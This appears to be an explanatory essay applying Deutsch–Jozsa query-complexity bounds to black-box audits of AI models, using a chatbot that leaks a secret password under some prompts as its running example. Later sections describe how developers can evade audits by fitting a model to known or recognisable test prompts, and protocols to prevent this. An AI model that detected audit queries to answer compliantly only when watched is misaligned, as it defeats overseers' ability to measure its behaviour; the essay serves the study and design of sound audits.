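# Auditing a black-box model by queries alone: what the Deutsch–Jozsa bounds imply and where their promise fails

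## What is the constant-or-balanced problem, and how does it model an audit?

The Deutsch–Jozsa problem is a puzzle from the theory of computation that goes back to *Rapid solution of problems by quantum computation* (Deutsch and Jozsa, 1992). It concerns a hidden function f that takes a string of n bits (zeros and ones) and returns a single bit. The function is constant if it returns the same value on all 2^n possible inputs, and balanced if it returns 1 on exactly half of them and 0 on the other half. In the usual version, the solver knows beforehand that f is one or the other and must find out which by asking for as few values of f as possible.

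Textbooks present the problem as an early example of a task on which a quantum computer needs far fewer steps than any ordinary ("classical") computer that must always answer correctly. An auditor who has to judge an AI model from its inputs and outputs alone, and cannot try every input, is in a similar position to the solver.

### Black boxes and queries

A black box, which computer scientists also call an oracle, is a system that an outsider can examine only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. A query is one input together with the box's answer. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (Watrous, 2025) builds a model of computation on these two ideas. The solver picks a string x, the box returns f(x), and the work is measured only by the number of queries. This count excludes any computing between queries and the construction of the box, which Watrous treats as part of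 preparing the input.

AI evaluators use "black box" in the same sense. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define black-box access as being able to query a system and observe its outputs. White-box access also covers the model's internal activations and fine-tuning. They report that outside evaluators of the most capable models often get only black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that developers decide whether to grant even that. Counting queries is also realistic. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat the number of queries, model access and computing power as the three resources that limit an auditor. Their simulated audits used 4 to 100 queries for each estimate of a classifier's bias between two groups, and 100 to 3,000 per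 language model to detect lies.

### An audit on three bits

Suppose an operator has given a chatbot a password and told it to keep the password secret. An auditor asks for the password in eight ways, by varying three features of the prompt: English or French, polite or blunt, and with no authorisation or a forged one. Three bits describe each prompt, so n = 3.

After each query, a judge decides whether the response broke the rule under audit. The judge may be a person, a written rule or another model. The behaviour function f gives 1 if the model's response to input x breaks the rule and 0 if it complies. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) write the same construction as f(x) = φ(x, M(x)), where M(x) is the model's response and φ is the labelling step, which may be done by hand. f therefore depends on the judge as well as the model.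 Couteau and colleagues also cover cases where the developer and auditor label the same response differently, which they consider particularly common in evaluations of safety and ethics.

The table gives three behaviour functions that the chatbot might have.

| Input x | Prompt | Constant (at 0) | Balanced | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | English, polite, no forgery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | English, polite, forgery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
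| 010 | English, blunt, no forgery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | English, blunt, forgery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | French, polite, no forgery | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | French, polite, forgery | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | French, blunt, no forgery | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | French, blunt, forgery | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A chatbot with the constant function never reveals the password. One with the balanced function reveals it whenever the prompt is in French, which is half of all inputs. One with the function in the last column reveals it only when the prompt is blunt, in French and includes a forged authorisation. The failure rate ε, the fraction of inputs on which f is 1, is 0 in the first case, 1/2 in the second and 1/8 in the third.

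A constant behaviour function can still be unsafe. A chatbot that reveals the password on all eight prompts, for example, is constant at 1. One query is enough to tell the two constants apart, because every prompt gets the same answer. An auditor who has established that the function is constant by ordinary queries already has that answer. The quantum algorithm produces the same measurement result for both constants, so it needs the additional query.

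Functions like the one in the last column are the reason for the promise, a guarantee that the solver receives before the test and that the test does not check. The promise here is that f is either constant or balanced, which means that the failure rate ε is 0, 1/2 or 1. A task with such a guarantee is called a promise problem. Watrous describes the functions that the promise excludes as "don't care" inputs, so a method may return anything on them and still count as correct. This convention can mislead an auditor. With the chatbot that fails only on 111, an auditor who tries five other prompts sees five zeros and reports "constant". A second auditor whose five prompts include 111 sees both values and reports "balanced". Both reports are false, although both auditors followed a method that is always correct under the promise.

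The promise excludes 184 of the 2^8 = 256 functions from even three bits to one, because they are neither constant nor balanced. Of the remaining 72, two are constant and 70 are balanced. *Quantum Simulation Logic, Oracles, and the Quantum Advantage* (2019) gives explicit circuits for all 72.

The word "function" also implies that each input has one fixed value. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt may reveal the password one time and not the next. An auditor can remove this randomness with greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next word fragment. Feng and Stiller (2026) did so in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, in experiments close to the password example. They planted secrets in language models and checked each secret against its own set of 4,096 (2^12) prompts, which corresponds to an audit with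 n = 12.

### Three query counts and three kinds of audit

How many queries the problem takes under the promise depends on whether the solver may err and on what machine the solver has. The three results are these:

- A deterministic classical method that is never wrong needs 2^(n-1)+1 queries in the worst case, one more than half of all inputs.
- A classical method that picks inputs at random and accepts a small chance of error needs a constant number of queries. The number depends on the error that the solver tolerates and not on n.
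- A quantum computer needs one quantum query and is never wrong. A quantum query is one use of the function on a superposition, a quantum state that combines many inputs, and it requires the function to run as a reversible quantum circuit.

A deterministic test of the chatbot needs 5 queries in the worst case. Four English prompts that all return 0 fit both the constant and the balanced column of the table, and a fifth prompt, which must be in French, decides between them. With 12 bits the count is 2,049, and with 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, it is roughly 6 × 10^29. According to the lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019), the large gap between quantum and classical methods exists only if no error is allowed. If the auditor accepts a small error, the ordinary random test removes most of the difficulty, as long as the promise holds.

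These distinctions give three kinds of audit. An exhaustive audit is deterministic and keeps querying until its verdict holds for every function that satisfies the promise and matches the answers so far. Under the constant-or-balanced promise, it can stop after querying just over half the inputs. With no promise, it must query every input before it can report that the model never breaks the rule.

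In a randomised audit, the auditor chooses inputs at random and accepts a small error probability δ, the chance, over those random choices, that the verdict is wrong. Feng and Stiller's experiments show how much the audit's ability to use so few queries depends on the promise. They had complete results for each set of 4,096 prompts, so they could work out what a smaller audit would have missed. For each of 30 combinations of a secret and a model state that leaked on at least one prompt, they selected 256 of the recorded results uniformly at random. The selection missed every leak in an expected 41% of the combinations. If the behaviour functions had been balanced, 256 random prompts would practically never have missed every leak.

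A sampled audit takes its inputs from a distribution that the auditor does not control. Couteau and colleagues call this black-box sampling and give recorded conversations between users and a chatbot as an example. The same division exists in property testing, the study of algorithms that inspect a small part of a large object to decide whether it has some property or is far from having it. *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms* (2020) contrasts testers that choose their queries with testers that receive only random labelled examples. The second kind is typically much less efficient, but random examples are often far easier to obtain.

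For the constant-or-balanced problem, the auditor loses nothing if the samples are uniform, since the random test draws its inputs uniformly anyway. Lopsided samples are the problem. If everyone who uses the chatbot writes in English, its logs will contain only zeros however long they grow, and the balanced function in the table will look constant.

### The 1992 version, without a promise

Deutsch and Jozsa themselves used no promise. They let f be any function on 2N inputs, where their N is half the number of inputs, or 2^(n-1) in the notation used above. The task was to find a true statement in a list of two:

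- (A) f is not constant.
- (B) f does not take the value 0 on exactly half of its inputs.

At least one of (A) and (B) is always true. If (A) is false, f is constant, so its outputs are either all zero or never zero, and (B) is true. For many functions both are true, and either answer is acceptable. Deutsch and Jozsa distinguish between evaluating a function, where only one output is right, and solving a problem, where any output with the required property will do. For example, finding the least prime factor of a number is evaluating a function, while finding some factor is solving a problem. A deterministic computer returns the same output every time, so it always does the harder task of evaluating a function. A quantum computer can return (A) on one run and (B) on the next when both are true.

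For three-bit functions the statements work out as follows.

| Type of function | How many | (A) | (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | true of none | true of all |
| Balanced | 70 | true of all | true of none |
| Neither | 184 | true of all | true of all |

Statement (B) is thus much weaker than "f is constant". It is true of 186 of the 256 functions, and only two of those are constant. An auditor who has proved (B) has shown only that the failure rate is not exactly one half. The chatbot may still reveal the password on one prompt in eight, on seven in eight or on all of them. The promise rules out the 184 functions that are neither constant nor balanced, which turns (B) into "constant" and (A) into "balanced". This makes the solver's answer far more informative, but the answer can be false if the promise is false, whereas the 1992 version's answer is true for any f.

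Deutsch and Jozsa also showed that a classical solver needs at most N+1 queries. For a function drawn at random from all possible ones, it needs about three on average (2.875 in the three-bit case), because a single 0 and a single 1 already prove (A). They warn that this average may not hold if someone who knows the solver's procedure deliberately picks a hard f. A developer who has seen the auditor's fixed list of prompts could do this. Deutsch and Jozsa's quantum method took two queries. In *Quantum Algorithms Revisited* (1998), Cleve, Ekert and colleagues stated the problem with the promise and solved it with one query.

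Deutsch and Jozsa wanted a problem that quantum computation solves with certainty, in a fixed time, and faster than any classical method, because earlier quantum methods sometimes gave no answer and were no faster on average. Watrous calls the query model "rigid and unnatural" as a model of practical computing, though very useful for developing and explaining quantum algorithms. None of this work was about audits, so applying the query model to audits of AI models is an analogy, and each part of it has to be tested.

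The restriction to inputs and outputs fits the position of many outside evaluators well, but Deutsch and Jozsa regarded the sealed box as an approximation. If f is a program on one's own computer, they note, treating it as an oracle assumes that studying its text would not give the answer faster than running it, which seemed obvious to them but hard to prove. An AI model's developer can study the model itself as well as run it, and may let an auditor do the same. The promise is the more doubtful part of the analogy, because someone would have to guarantee, before any testing, that the model breaks the rule on no prompts, all prompts or exactly half of them.

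## Why does certainty require more than half of all inputs?

A deterministic auditor who relies on the promise needs 2^(n-1)+1 queries in the worst case. The proof must show that this many queries always suffice and that no smaller number does.

Querying 2^(n-1)+1 different inputs is enough for certainty because a balanced function never gives the same answer on more than half of its inputs. If all the answers agree, f cannot be balanced, so under the promise it must be constant. If any two answers differ, f is not constant, so it must be balanced.

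Computer scientists use an adversary argument to show that fewer queries are not enough. *Decision Trees* (Arora and Barak, 2006) describes an opponent who has not fixed the hidden object in advance and builds it in response to the queries, keeping the solver uncertain for as long as possible. Against this auditor, the opponent answers 0 every time. After 2^(n-1) different queries, half of the inputs remain. The function f is constant if it is 0 on all of them and balanced if it is 1 on all of them. Both functions satisfy the promise and match every answer so far, so the auditor cannot be certain of either verdict without one more query.

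In the three-bit example, 70 balanced functions are possible before the first query. If every answer is 0, 35 remain possible after one query, 15 after two, 5 after three, 1 after four and none after five.

Choosing the prompts carefully does not change this. An auditor of the chatbot might try 000, 011, 101 and 110, which cover all four combinations of every pair of features (language and tone, for example). If all four prompts return 0, one balanced function still fits, in which the chatbot reveals the password whenever an odd number of the three features (French, blunt, forged authorisation) is present.

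Choosing each query in light of earlier answers does not help either. Buhrman and de Wolf (2002), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, describe such adaptive methods as trees in which each answer determines the next query. The opponent always answers 0, so the auditor follows a single path through the tree and could have written down its queries beforehand. Deutsch and Jozsa made their version of the argument for inputs "chosen in any way whatsoever". As Watrous notes, a deterministic method with too few queries fails systematically, since there is at least one function on which it gives the wrong verdict every time.

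### What it takes to prove each verdict

Now suppose someone who knows the whole behaviour function, perhaps a developer or a whistleblower, tells the auditor which prompts to try. The auditor does not trust this person but can check each answer.

If the function is balanced, the helper can prove it with only two prompts, one that returns 0 and one that returns 1. If it is constant, the helper cannot shorten the work, because any 2^(n-1) identical answers are also consistent with some balanced function, whoever picked the prompts. For the three-bit chatbot, proving "balanced" takes two answers and proving "constant" takes five.

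A certificate is a set of queried inputs and answers that, given the promise, proves a verdict. Buhrman and de Wolf define a function's certificate complexity as the size of its smallest certificate, and a problem's as the largest of these sizes across all functions the promise allows. The constant-or-balanced problem therefore has certificate complexity 2^(n-1)+1, the same as its deterministic query count.

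One example is the OR problem, which is to determine whether a list of bits contains at least one 1. Finding a single 1 proves that it does, but proving that it doesn't requires checking every bit. If the bits are the values of f on all prompts, the problem is to determine whether the model ever breaks the rule. One prompt that makes the chatbot reveal the password refutes the claim that it never does so, even without a promise about f.

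A short certificate can still be hard to find. The opponent can answer 0 on half of the inputs and 1 on the next one queried, so that a deterministic auditor needs all 2^(n-1)+1 queries to conclude "balanced". Similarly, finding a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may take months, but anybody can then check it with one query.

Deutsch and Jozsa expressed this asymmetry in terms of complexity theory. P is the class of yes/no questions that a computer can answer in time polynomial in the size of the problem. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. They remarked that, for a black-box function, deciding whether statement (A), "f is not constant", is true is in NP but not in P. Two differing answers prove it, but finding them can take exponentially many queries. Deciding whether (B) is true, that f does not take the value 0 on exactly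 half of its inputs, is not even in NP. When f is constant, a proof of (B) needs 2^(n-1)+1 answers. Under the promise, (B) means "constant", so the verdict an auditor would most like to give a compliant model has no short proof.

### Random order with no error allowed

Random choices can reduce the average number of queries needed for certainty in some problems. Arora and Barak give the example of a majority vote among three bits. A deterministic method has to read all three bits in the worst case. A method that reads them in random order needs at most 8/3 queries on average, because it can stop as soon as two bits agree.

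The auditor of a constant-or-balanced function can also query in random order until the answers prove which kind it is. The error probability δ is then zero, but the number of queries varies by chance. If the function is balanced, the auditor needs about two queries after the first, because each has at least an even chance of giving a different answer from the first. The exact average, including the first query, is 3 − 2/(2^(n-1)+1), or 2.6 queries for three bits.

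A constant function gives the same answer whatever the order of the queries, so the auditor always needs the full 2^(n-1)+1 queries, compared with an average of less than three for a balanced function. This agrees with a general rule that Arora and Barak state, that a randomised method that never errs needs, on its worst input, an average number of queries at least equal to the certificate complexity.

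Deutsch and Jozsa calculated that a randomly chosen f takes about three queries on average. This is consistent with a worst case of more than half of all inputs, because constant functions are so rare. Only 2 of the 2^4096 functions on 12 bits are constant, so the queries they require hardly affect the average. The average is of little use for auditing a chatbot trained to keep secrets, because its behaviour function was not chosen at random. If the training worked, the function is constant and the audit takes the maximum number of queries. An auditor can use fewer queries on such a model only by stopping before the proof is complete and accepting some chance of error.

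### How much the promise saves

By the same adversary argument, an auditor without the promise needs all 2^n queries to certify that f is constant. The opponent answers 0 to the first 2^n − 1 queries and can still choose 0 or 1 for the last input, which determines whether f is constant.

The promise therefore reduces the number of queries needed for certainty by slightly less than half. Because each additional input bit doubles the number of inputs, an auditor who can test every 30-bit input without the promise can handle only 31 bits with it, and that takes one extra query.

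A stronger promise saves only one query for each additional input on which a faulty model is guaranteed to fail. Gruska, Qiu and Zheng (2014), in *Generalizations of the distributed Deutsch-Jozsa promise problem*, study functions that are either 0 everywhere or 1 on at least m inputs, where m is half of all inputs or more. A deterministic method needs 2^n − m + 1 queries to distinguish the two kinds, because the opponent can answer 0 until only m inputs remain, and these could all be 1. Even if a faulty chatbot were guaranteed to fail on 99% of prompts, the auditor would still need to query slightly more than 1% of all prompts. The same reasoning works for smaller m, and the count is again 2^n when m = 1, since a faulty model may then fail on only one prompt.

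Loosening the promise can add surprisingly few queries, but a verdict of "constant" then no longer rules out exceptions. *Characterizations of symmetrically partial Boolean functions with exact quantum query complexity* (2016) allows the "constant" function up to a fixed number of exceptions, e. The deterministic query count rises to 2^(n-1)+e+1, one more query per exception. With three bits and one exception, it is six. Five queries would not be enough if they returned four 0s and a single 1, because the other three prompts could all return 0, which makes the function nearly constant, or all return 1, which makes it balanced.

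The chatbot that fails only on 111 satisfies this looser promise, and six queries are always enough to classify it correctly as nearly constant. But the auditor may never have tried 111, and a chatbot correctly classified as nearly constant can still reveal its password. The test needs few extra queries because it allows for exceptions without having to find them.

### How large an exhaustive audit becomes

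For some systems, querying every input is practical even without a promise. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, tested small neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five measurements, including the distance and heading of the other aircraft. Jia and Rinard added a step that rounds each measurement to the nearest value on a fixed list of between 4 and 41 values, which leaves 860,672 possible inputs. One processor core ran the larger of their two networks on all of them in 0.87 seconds, whereas a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations needed 171 seconds to check a single safety property.

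The rounding step stays in place when the network is in use, so the network never receives an input that the test did not cover. The result is therefore a proof about the deployed system, but its measurements are coarser. Jia and Rinard recommend the method only for networks with few inputs and where the rounded values are accurate enough for the task.

Text models have far more possible inputs, even in very small versions. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Four numbers give 64^4, or about 16.8 million, sequences, which is equivalent to 24 input bits. This was the longest input for which they could feasibly test every sequence, and a fifth number would have multiplied the work by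 64. Testing every sequence gave exact accuracies, which averaged 99.92% across 151 networks. If f is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, it was 1 on an average of 0.08% of inputs, so f was typically neither constant nor balanced.

Checking every 32-bit input is still feasible if the component is fast. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision* (2025), Gladman, Innocente and colleagues measured the errors that software libraries make when they compute functions such as the sine. For functions of one 32-bit number, they checked all 4.3 billion finite values, so the largest error they report is the largest there is. For 64-bit numbers, they could only search for bad cases, so the largest error they found is a lower bound on the true maximum. They therefore write that the square root "is correctly rounded" for all 32-bit inputs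 but "seems to be correctly rounded" for 64-bit ones.

According to a comment in the Rust programming language's test code, running through every 32-bit pattern takes about an hour, and doing the same for larger formats is infeasible. At the same speed, running through every 64-bit pattern would take about 490,000 years.

The table compares these domains at 1,000 queries a second, which is slower than the tests above but generous for a large language model.

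| Domain | Input bits | Time with the promise | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance network, rounded inputs | about 20 | 7 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Four numbers between 0 and 63 | 24 | 2.3 hours | 4.7 hours |
| One 32-bit number | 32 | 25 days | 50 days |
| Five characters of text, at 8 bits each | 40 | 17 years | 35 years |
| One 64-bit number | 64 | 290 million years | 580 million years |
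| 100-token prompt | about 1,661 | 1.6 × 10^489 years | 3.2 × 10^489 years |

The last row concerns a language model that reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100 = 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, and numbering them all takes about 1,661 bits. A prompt of 100 tokens is a short paragraph, and many real prompts are much longer. Hardware a trillion times faster would reduce the exponent in the number of years by only 12.

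Most of these prompts are gibberish, but excluding the gibberish does not make the audit feasible. Even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, 10^100 prompts would remain. These counts also assume that the model could have any behaviour function that the promise allows. A model with a short description can have only some of these functions, so an auditor who knows a limit on the description's length may need fewer queries.

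An auditor can also shorten the list of prompts, as Feng and Stiller did for their planted secrets. Testing every prompt on such a list is feasible and gives a certain result, but only for those prompts.

This difficulty predates language models. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra considered a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible inputs would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His conclusion is too strong for systems with small domains, such as the collision-avoidance networks, because testing every input does show the absence of faults. For systems with much larger domains, it holds as long as the auditor treats the system as a black box and insists on certainty.

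Dijkstra also asked why every multiplication should be right when the circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime. He answered that nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform. Similarly, a chatbot's users will send only a tiny fraction of the 10^500 possible prompts, and the auditor cannot know beforehand which ones.

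## Why do a few random queries suffice under the promise?

An auditor who accepts a small error probability δ can stop long before querying half of all inputs. The auditor queries k inputs chosen uniformly at random and returns "balanced" if any two answers differ, or "constant" if all k agree.

A constant function never gives two different answers, so the auditor always classifies it correctly. The auditor makes a mistake only if f is balanced and all k answers agree. Each random query then returns 0 with probability 1/2, so the probability of k zeros is 2^(-k), and the probability of k ones is the same. The error probability on a balanced function is therefore 2^(1-k).

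The error probability therefore halves with each further query, from 1/16 (6.25%) after five queries to 1/512 after ten and less than one in a million after 21.

The number of input bits n does not appear in the formula. A balanced function returns 1 on half of its inputs, whether there are eight of them or 10^500, so a random query finds one of these with probability one half in both cases. The same 21 queries would be enough for the three-bit chatbot and for a language model with 100-token prompts, if the promise held for both. This result depends on the fraction one half, which the promise guarantees. If a model failed on only one prompt in a thousand, ten random queries would miss every failure 99% of the time.

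The formula applies when the auditor can draw the same input twice, which wastes queries when there are few inputs. With three random prompts for the three-bit chatbot, the error probability is 1/4 if repeats are allowed. Without repeats, there are 56 possible sets of three prompts. A balanced function returns three zeros on four of these sets and three ones on another four, so the error probability is 8/56, or 1/7. In general it is 2·C(N/2, k)/C(N, k), where k is the number of queries, N = 2^n and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For three bits and k = 5 this is zero, which agrees with the exhaustive audit. Avoiding repeats hardly matters for larger domains. With ten queries on 4,096 prompts, it lowers the error probability from 1 in 512 to about 1 in 518.

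### Where the factor of two comes from

Some texts give the error as 2^(-k). For example, Galindo and Martín-Delgado's *Information and Computation* puts the error probability after k agreeing answers below 2^(-k). This counts only one of the two ways all the answers can agree. Portugal's *Basic Quantum Algorithms* (2026) counts both and gets 2^(1-k).

With one query (k = 1), the auditor has no second answer to compare, so it always reports "constant" and is wrong about every balanced function. Its error probability on those functions is therefore 1, which matches 2^(1-k) and rules out a formula that gives 1/2.

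*Broken promises and quantum algorithms* (Brazier and Plenio, 2018) multiplies the error by p, the probability that the function is balanced. If balanced and constant functions are equally likely, this gives an average error of about 2^(-k) over both kinds. That average depends on an assumption about where the functions come from, whereas 2^(1-k) holds for every balanced function.

An auditor may also care about only one of the two mistakes. After ten zeros, the auditor would report that the chatbot never reveals the password, and after ten ones, that it always does. If the chatbot reveals it on half of all prompts, each of these false reports has a probability of 1 in 1,024. With k queries, the probability of wrongly clearing the model is 2^(-k), and the probability of making it look worse than it is is the same.

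### Why chosen inputs do no better

An auditor who always uses the four prompts 000, 011, 101 and 110 is always wrong about two of the 70 balanced functions and right about the other 68. The two are the chatbot that reveals the password when an odd number of features is present, and the same function with its values reversed. An auditor who draws four different prompts at random is wrong about each of the 70 functions with probability 1/35. Both auditors have the same average error rate over the 70 functions, but only the one with fixed prompts always fails on some of them.

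A similar argument shows that no method of choosing k different inputs, even one that uses earlier answers, has a lower worst-case error than choosing them at random. Suppose the auditor first relabels all the inputs in a secret random order. When the method selects input 000, the auditor queries whichever prompt now has that label. Relabelling doesn't change the number of ones, so constant functions stay constant and balanced functions stay balanced. Any limit on the method's worst-case error therefore still holds, even though the prompts the auditor queries are now a random selection.

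A few random queries suffice because the verdict depends only on how many inputs give 1. Properties that depend only on this count are called symmetric. *A Characterization of Constant-Sample Testable Properties* (Blais and Yoshida, 2018) describes it as folklore that a constant number of uniformly random samples is enough to test any symmetric property. The result applies here because balanced functions differ from both constant functions on half of all inputs, which makes them far from constant in the property-testing sense.

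Choosing inputs does help when a property depends on how a function's values at different inputs are related. For example, a function is linear if f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y) for all x and y, where ⊕ adds bits without carrying. A tester can check this on a few chosen triples x, y and x ⊕ y. A few random inputs from a large domain almost never form such a triple. Blais and Yoshida list linearity among the properties that no constant number of random samples can test.

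Choosing the queries would also help an auditor who knew where any failures would be. If a faulty chatbot were certain to fail on exactly the French prompts, testing one English and one French prompt would show whether the chatbot was faulty. But the constant-or-balanced promise fixes the number of failures and gives no information about their location.

### The lower bound

No classical test with k queries can do much better than this one. The proof uses Yao's minimax principle, which *On Quantum Versions of the Yao Principle* describes as an equivalence between randomness inside an algorithm and randomness in its inputs. A randomised test amounts to picking a deterministic test at random, so its average error over any mix of functions is at least that of the best deterministic test on the same mix. Its error on the worst function is at least that average.

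It remains to find a mix on which every deterministic test does badly. Let the function be balanced with probability p, with all balanced functions equally likely, and otherwise constant, with 0 and 1 equally likely. If two of the k answers differ, the test can safely report "balanced". For a balanced function, all k answers agree with some probability q, which is about 2^(1-k) whichever inputs the test queries. The test then has to settle on a verdict:

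- If it reports "constant", its overall error is p·q.
- If it reports "balanced", its overall error is 1 − p.

The two errors are equal when p = 1/(1+q), and every deterministic test then errs with probability at least q/(1+q). Substituting q = 2^(1-k) gives a lower bound of 1/(2^(k-1)+1). The exact q comes from the formula for distinct inputs, so the bound is slightly lower when k is not small compared with the number of inputs.

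With ten queries, the lower bound on the error is about 1 in 513, and the simple test achieves 1 in 512. With 20 queries, the bound is about 1 in 524,000, so an auditor of a large domain needs 21 queries to get the error below one in a million.

The small remaining gap exists because the simple test errs only on balanced functions. An auditor can spread the errors across both kinds of function by sometimes reporting "balanced" when all the answers agree. With two queries, doing this one time in three gives an error probability of exactly 1/3 on both kinds. *Fourier 1-norm and quantum speed-up* also gives this figure, and *Quantum Computing* includes constructing such a test as an exercise. With a single query the bound is 1/2, so a classical auditor can do no better than guess.

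Bera (2015), in *A Different Deutsch-Jozsa*, used a different method to prove a weaker lower bound on the error, 2^(-2k) for k queries. For six queries this is 1 in 4,096, far below the error of about 1 in 32 that Bera calculates for the simple test. Yao's principle raises the bound to about 1 in 33, so the simple test is nearly optimal.

### What the error probability refers to

The error probability δ is taken over the auditor's random choice of inputs, with the function fixed. If many auditors each tested the same balanced chatbot with ten random prompts, about one in 512 would report "constant". This is different from the probability that a chatbot reported as "constant" is in fact balanced. Portugal calls 1 − 2^(1-k) the probability that the output "f is constant" is correct, which is easy to misread as a statement about the function.

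Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 chatbots, 900 balanced and 100 constant, with five random queries each. The auditor will judge all 100 constant chatbots to be constant, but also about 56 of the balanced ones. About 36% of the "constant" verdicts are then wrong, even though the test has only a 6.25% chance of misjudging a balanced chatbot. If only 10 of the 1,000 chatbots were balanced, about one "constant" verdict in 1,600 would be wrong. The table shows how these results change with more queries.

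| Queries per chatbot | Error probability on a balanced function | Wrong "constant" verdicts if 900 of 1,000 are balanced | Wrong "constant" verdicts if 10 of 1,000 are balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 36% | 1 in 1,600 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 1 in 58 | 1 in 51,000 |
| 21 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 117,000 | 1 in 104 million |

By Bayes' rule, k agreeing answers multiply the odds that the function is balanced by 2^(1-k). Four extra queries more than offset a starting belief that a balanced function is nine times as likely as a constant one. Under the promise, a few extra queries can therefore overcome even strong suspicion. An auditor who does not know the starting odds can still report δ, which does not depend on them, but cannot turn it into a probability that this particular model is safe.

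### Why the inputs must be secret and fresh

The guarantee holds for any function that was fixed before the auditor drew the inputs. It fails if the developer can fit the function to the draw. A public list of test prompts is a deterministic audit, even if somebody drew the list at random. If the list contains at most half of all inputs, some balanced function returns 0 on every input in it.

Suppose the developer of a chatbot with 4,096 possible prompts knows which ten the auditor will use. A model that complies on those ten and fails on 2,048 of the others is balanced, yet it passes every time, instead of one time in 1,024 with random prompts. This can also happen without any intent to cheat, if the developer repeatedly tests a model on a public list and fixes only the failures found there.

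The auditor therefore has to draw the inputs after the developer has fixed the model, and keep them secret until the model has answered. The auditor has to draw new inputs for the next version. Prompts from real use may be secret and recent, but the auditor does not control their distribution, so the calculation above does not apply to them.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give an example of what can happen when a company sees the queries. Meta runs a public library of the advertisements on its platforms, and Japanese regulators searched it for scams. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had monitored the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, run the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. As a result, the regulators' searches understated how many scam advertisements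 were on the platform.

A company that knows the audit set may need to change only a few answers to pass. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit that compares how often a model gives a favourable answer to each of two groups, using 200 queries per group. Changing two of the 400 answers is enough to hide a gap that exceeds the permitted limit by one percentage point.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a platform can manipulate an audit more easily if it knows all the queries before it has to answer. Sending them one at a time can therefore make manipulation harder. This is not enough for the constant-or-balanced problem, because an operator who can recognise an audit query can return a compliant answer to each one without knowing what comes next.

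Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol in which the company has to answer before the auditor chooses which answers to check. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate inputs. The company runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest that commits the company to its answers. The auditor then draws a random subset of the inputs and reads the corresponding answers by private information retrieval, which lets someone look up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.

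Unpredictable queries make cheating much more laborious when the function is balanced. Suppose the model fails on 1,000 of 2,000 candidate prompts. A company that knew which ten prompts the auditor would check would have to falsify about five answers. Without that knowledge, it would have to falsify about 870 for an even chance that ten random answers all look compliant.

The protocol does not stop a company from falsifying every answer. To catch this, auditors include some inputs whose true answers they already know, for example from querying the public version of the service. In simulated fairness audits on three datasets, hiding the audit set often roughly doubled the probability of detecting falsified answers. On a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 known answers.

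## How does the number of queries grow when failures are rarer than one half?

The randomised audit needs few queries under the constant-or-balanced promise because a balanced function is 1 on half of all inputs. Suppose the auditor is promised only that the model either never breaks the rule or breaks it on at least a fraction ε of inputs. The auditor again queries k inputs at random and reports a fault if any answer is 1. If all the answers are 0, the auditor reports that the model never breaks the rule.

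A compliant model always passes this test. A faulty model passes only if every query misses its failures. Each query misses with probability at most 1 − ε, so the error probability is at most (1 − ε)^k. Since 1 − ε is never greater than e^(−ε), the error is also at most e^(−εk), which is no more than δ when

k ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

For δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the auditor needs roughly 3/ε queries.

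| Failure rate ε | Queries for δ = 5% | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 | 0.005 seconds |
| 1% | 299 | 0.3 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 30 seconds |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 35 days |
| One input among 2^n | 95% of 2^n | 33 years if n = 40 |

Low failure rates matter for a system that many people use. A service that fails on one prompt in a million and answers 100 million prompts a day fails about 100 times a day. The formula also holds for inputs drawn from a non-uniform distribution, as long as ε is the failure rate under that distribution.

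Reducing the error probability δ adds far fewer queries than reducing ε by the same factor. Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million, a factor of 50,000, multiplies the number of queries by only 4.6, while lowering ε by that factor multiplies it by 50,000.

The number of input bits n appears only in the last row, where a faulty model may fail on a single input. If the auditor picks k different inputs at random, they include the failing one with probability k/2^n. To find it with 95% probability, the auditor has to query 95% of all inputs, which is 3,892 prompts out of 4,096. Accepting a 5% chance of missing the failure therefore saves only about 5% of the queries. The promise in this row excludes no functions, because every function is either 0 everywhere or 1 on at least one input. In the Deutsch–Jozsa problem, random queries can succeed with a constant number of queries because the promise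 leaves a gap between a failure rate of 0 and one of 1/2.

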